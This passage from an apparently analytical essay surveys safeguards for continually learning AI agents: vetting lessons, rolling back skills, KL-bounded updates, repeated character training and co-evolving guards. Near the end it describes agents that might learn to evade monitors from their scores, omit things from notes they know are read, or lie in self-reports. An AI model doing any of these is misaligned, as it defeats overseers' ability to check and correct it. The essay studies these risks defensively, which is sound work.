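All three are matters of degree. The table applies them to four designs.

| Design | Are updates bounded? | Can people read them? | Who receives them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Partly: deleting the notes restores the tested agent | Yes | One agent, unless someone copies the files |
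| Shared skill library | Partly, though new programs can give agents new abilities | Yes, but programs take more expertise | Every agent that loads the library |
| Daily weight updates | Only if the developer enforces a limit | No | Every agent that runs on the model |
| Stored activations, such as cartridges | Partly: removing the file restores the tested agent | Not directly, though a file may correspond to a known document | One agent or many |

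Even private notes can change an agent a great deal, as when they led Shao and colleagues' coding agent to refuse requests less often. Keeping the model fixed makes such changes easy to undo, though it doesn't prevent them.

Skills are easier to review when agents share them. A company with ten million agents could never review all their private notes, but it could review each skill in a shared library once. The risk is that if a reviewer misses a bad skill, every agent gets it.

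### Checking an update before it takes effect

Testing a lesson first might have stopped the coding agent described earlier from running its rebuild command on the wrong project. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose the following procedure:

1. The agent writes down the lesson, when it applies, what effect to expect and how to check for that effect.
2. The system adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's work with and without it. By default it uses eight tasks that the lesson should help with, 16 that might show it to be too broad, and 16 that the agent already does well.
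3. The system keeps the lesson if it helps enough on the first group, rarely fails on the second and does almost no damage on the third.
4. If a useful lesson fails only in one kind of situation, the system narrows it and tests it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

In the example, the website project would belong to the second group, and the system might restrict the lesson to the payments service.

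In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that were useful enough to pass the first test because they failed too often elsewhere. When the researchers removed the tasks designed to break a lesson, the share of accepted updates that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

This method needs tasks whose results a program can check, which excludes much office work. Sixteen tasks is also a small sample, since a lesson that goes wrong in one of every ten similar situations would pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

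Checks can also reject good lessons. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned to trade in simulated markets, some based on real cryptocurrency data. Safeguards on updates cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%.

Lessons that are harmless on their own can still conflict, so the system also needs to test them together. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard that repeats all the old tests under the agent's current rules. It reports a failure if any result gets worse by more than a set amount, even if others improve. The guard can detect only what the tests measure, which in this case was task performance, not values. A company could add tests for refusals, but changes in the agent's goals would be harder to test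 for.

### Keeping versions and rolling back

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing an agent's skills in a system such as Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code. The record shows who or what made each change, and a company can restore any earlier version. The guide also recommends human review of skills for medicine, finance and law, and advises against letting current products modify their own weights.

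According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Google's Gemini CLI already asks for approval before it applies any memory or skill it has extracted automatically, and Prime Agent keeps a history of updates that users can reverse. A proper rollback also has to restore the search indexes and settings that depended on the deleted memory.

Deleting a bad skill may not be enough, because the agent may have used it to write others. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through 50 command-line tasks in each of five rounds, writing new skills as it went. Without checks, its success rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth, when it had 179 skills. With checks on each skill and on combinations of skills, it reached 72% with only 37 skills.

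The researchers then deleted the eight skills that had caused harm in the unchecked library. Success rose by only about two percentage points. One faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, for example, had led the agent to write two more, which stayed in the library after it was deleted. When the researchers also deleted every skill descended from those eight, the agent recovered about seven of the 12 points lost.

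Shang and colleagues call this kind of damage irreversible. That seems too strong if a company keeps complete copies of the library, because it could restore the copy from the third round. But the company would first have to notice the decline, and it would lose everything useful the agent had learned since that round. The experiment was small, and the scores above come from the tasks the agent learned on. On 25 separate tasks, the checked library raised success from 32% to 44%.

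### Limiting the distance from the tested version

Nobody can read a change to a model's weights in the way they can read a new skill. Developers can instead limit how far the change moves the model's behaviour, usually by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, let p(y | x) be the probability that the updated model gives the answer y, and let q(y | x) be the tested model's probability of giving it. The divergence is

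D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x) log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)),

with the sum taken over all possible answers. For each answer, the logarithm shows how much more likely the updated model is to give it than the tested model was. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the updated model gives. It is zero if the models behave identically, and it grows large when the updated model often gives answers that the tested one almost never gave.

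The developer then trains the model to minimise

task loss + β × D(p ‖ q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the penalty on changed weights described earlier, but it applies to what the model does.

The divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Suppose the tested model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and the updated model refuses it 90% of the time. If both models comply whenever they don't refuse, the divergence is about 0.14. A harmless change, such as using a bulleted list to answer an ordinary question 90% of the time instead of 50%, gives a larger divergence of about 0.37. A developer who averages over ordinary prompts could therefore miss a serious loss of refusals.

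A penalty also doesn't put a firm limit on an update, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. To set one, the developer has to reject any update whose divergence on a given prompt exceeds ε. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of answer to that prompt then changes by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, this is ten percentage points, which is still a lot for behaviour that should almost never happen. The developer must always compare the update with the tested version, because many small changes from one version to the next can add up to a large one.

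*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that a KL penalty can suppress emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads more widely. But even a little training without the penalty can let the bad behaviour spread.

### Repeating character training

Developers could also regularly restore a model's values by repeating its character training. *A list of research directions in character training* describes an open-source method for such training by Maiya and colleagues. A stronger model with a constitution (a statement of values) in its context window first shows the student model how to respond. The student then trains on its own reflections about the constitution and on ten-turn conversations about it between two copies of itself.

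Subramani and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of daily character training to an update cycle like the one Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor. Cursor's published cycle includes no character training, so its results don't show whether this would work.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the daily treatment. Suppose each day's work lowers the refusal rate by two percentage points, and character training then recovers a share r of the total loss so far. The remaining loss eventually settles at

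2(1 − r) / r

percentage points. If r is 72%, the share that brief safety training recovered in one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, the lasting loss is under one point. If r is 10%, it is 18 points.

Real values may not recover so smoothly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reference book, reports that training a model's character is more robust than describing it in a prompt, but that there was little public research on the method as of mid-2026. No one knows what a model might lose if it were trained this way every day.

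### Safeguards that learn too

A fixed safeguard may become outdated as agents face new tasks and attacks. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards that learn from the agent's work while the model doing the work stays fixed. After every task, their system revises a set of readable instructions, memories, skills and permissions. It also occasionally updates the weights of a guard, a separate, smaller model that judges whether the agent's actions are safe. A KL penalty keeps the guard close to its original version.

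The agent, built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, went through 1,024 learning episodes in a fixed order. Of these, 404 tested general safety and 620 involved deliberate attacks. The guard trained on the first 512 episodes. The researchers then stopped all learning and ran 300 new tests, of which 100 tested general safety and 200 were attacks in situations the agent had not met before.

| Safeguard | Unsafe outcomes while learning | Tasks completed while learning | Unsafe outcomes in new tests | Tasks completed in new tests |
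|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% | 74.7% | 18.7% |
| A fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| SafeHarness, a fixed set of rules | 40.4% | 43.7% | 27.7% | 62.1% |
| SHE, a set of rules that learns | 24.1% | 63.9% | 29.2% | 54.4% |
| SafeCoEvo | 14.0% | 76.1% | 7.7% | 81.3% |

SafeCoEvo made the agent both safer and more useful overall, so the safety gain did not come just from blocking more actions. Most of the benefit came from the readable part. Even with the guard unchanged, the agent had unsafe outcomes in only 7.7% of the new tests and completed 80% of the tasks.

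All of the improvement in the new tests was on the attacks. SafeCoEvo's learning cut the share of attacks that led to unsafe outcomes from 20% to 0% and raised the agent's task completion from 2% to 88%. On the 100 general safety tests, however, learning raised unsafe outcomes from 17% to 23% and lowered task completion from 73% to 68%, though those differences are small enough to be chance. A guard trained on all 1,024 episodes brought unsafe outcomes back to 17%. On two other benchmarks, the trained guard also raised slightly more false alarms.

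The conditions were favourable because after each task the system received the benchmark's official verdict on whether the outcome was safe. A company often wouldn't find out whether an outcome was safe, or would find out much later. Since the model doing the tasks never changed, the experiment also doesn't show whether safeguards can keep up with an agent that is learning too.

An agent that keeps learning might learn to evade the monitors that check its work. If it sees how a monitor scores its work and learns from those scores, it is in effect training to do so. Subramani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the monitor's scores separate from the agent's learning. They also suggest holding back each update until the monitor has approved the output it is based on, so that the agent never learns from rejected work.

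### The case for learning through text

Most of these safeguards work well with notes and skill files, because a reviewer can read them, a program can compare old and new versions, and a company can delete them without retraining the model. SafeCoEvo's results suggest that a safeguard can also store much of what it needs to learn as text. For these reasons, some safety researchers want future agents to resemble today's coding agents, which store memories in ordinary files that people can edit.

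But people cannot read everything the agents write. If 1,000 agents each do ten tasks a day and write 1,000 tokens of notes per task, they produce ten million tokens a day, or roughly 7.5 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 500 hours to read one day's notes. The company would have to rely on other models for most of the review and ask people to look at the riskiest changes.

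A reviewer also may not be able to tell from a note how an agent will use it. Zhao and colleagues found that notes about harmless tasks made agents more willing to do harmful ones, so a reviewer could have approved every note. Reading the agent's reasoning as well would help, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Text files are also easy to copy, which helps unwanted goals spread.

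These problems weaken the case for text without reversing it, since weight updates are harder still to inspect and correct.

### How learning could improve safety

If a learning agent misbehaves in a situation its developer did not foresee, the developer could correct the fault by training it on that case immediately instead of waiting for the next model. Subramani and colleagues think this might work better than the usual remedy of adding another instruction, but they are unsure whether a method that teaches skills efficiently would teach values equally well.

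If an agent's memories were readable, overseers could inspect them as well as its actions and reasoning. A commenter on their essay suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it says. Its notes would be less reliable evidence if the agent knew people were reading them, since it could leave things out.

Memory could also make an agent's reports about itself more accurate. Some developers train models to admit misbehaviour when asked, but by then a model may no longer have its earlier reasoning. OpenAI, at least, removes this reasoning from the context window after the model answers. A lasting record would help an honest agent explain what it did and why. A dishonest agent could still lie, but an overseer could check its account against the record.

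### Can researchers steer the field?

Safety researchers who favour readable memory could try to improve it, so that companies have less reason to use anything else. Early choices might last, because programmers would build tools around text files and use them to find faults. A company that switched to unreadable memory would lose those tools, so the new method would have to be considerably better to be worth adopting.

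One objection to improving text-based learning for safety is that better memory also makes agents more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots easier to steer, but it also made them useful enough to sell to the public, which probably sped up AI development. Training models to reason in writing had similarly mixed effects. A researcher who improves text-based learning might likewise bring forward the dangers they hoped to reduce. How much this matters depends on whether companies would have made the same improvement anyway. They already have strong commercial reasons to improve agents' notes, so a safety researcher may add little by doing the same. Work on testing or reversing updates seems easier to justify because it helps safety more directly, although reliable checks would also make learning agents easier to sell.

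Competition could push companies to abandon safer designs. Subramani and colleagues expect open-source developers to release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread. If those agents were much more capable, companies would be under pressure to follow. If notes are good enough for most jobs, as HunterJay argues, the pressure would be weak. It would be strongest in fields such as cancer research, where an agent might need to build up new ideas over a long time and where Byrnes thinks notes would fail.

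Companies might respond by keeping their most adaptable agents for internal use and regularly releasing fixed, tested copies to customers. Their own staff would work with the agents that keep changing, and those agents would have access to the systems used to build their successors.
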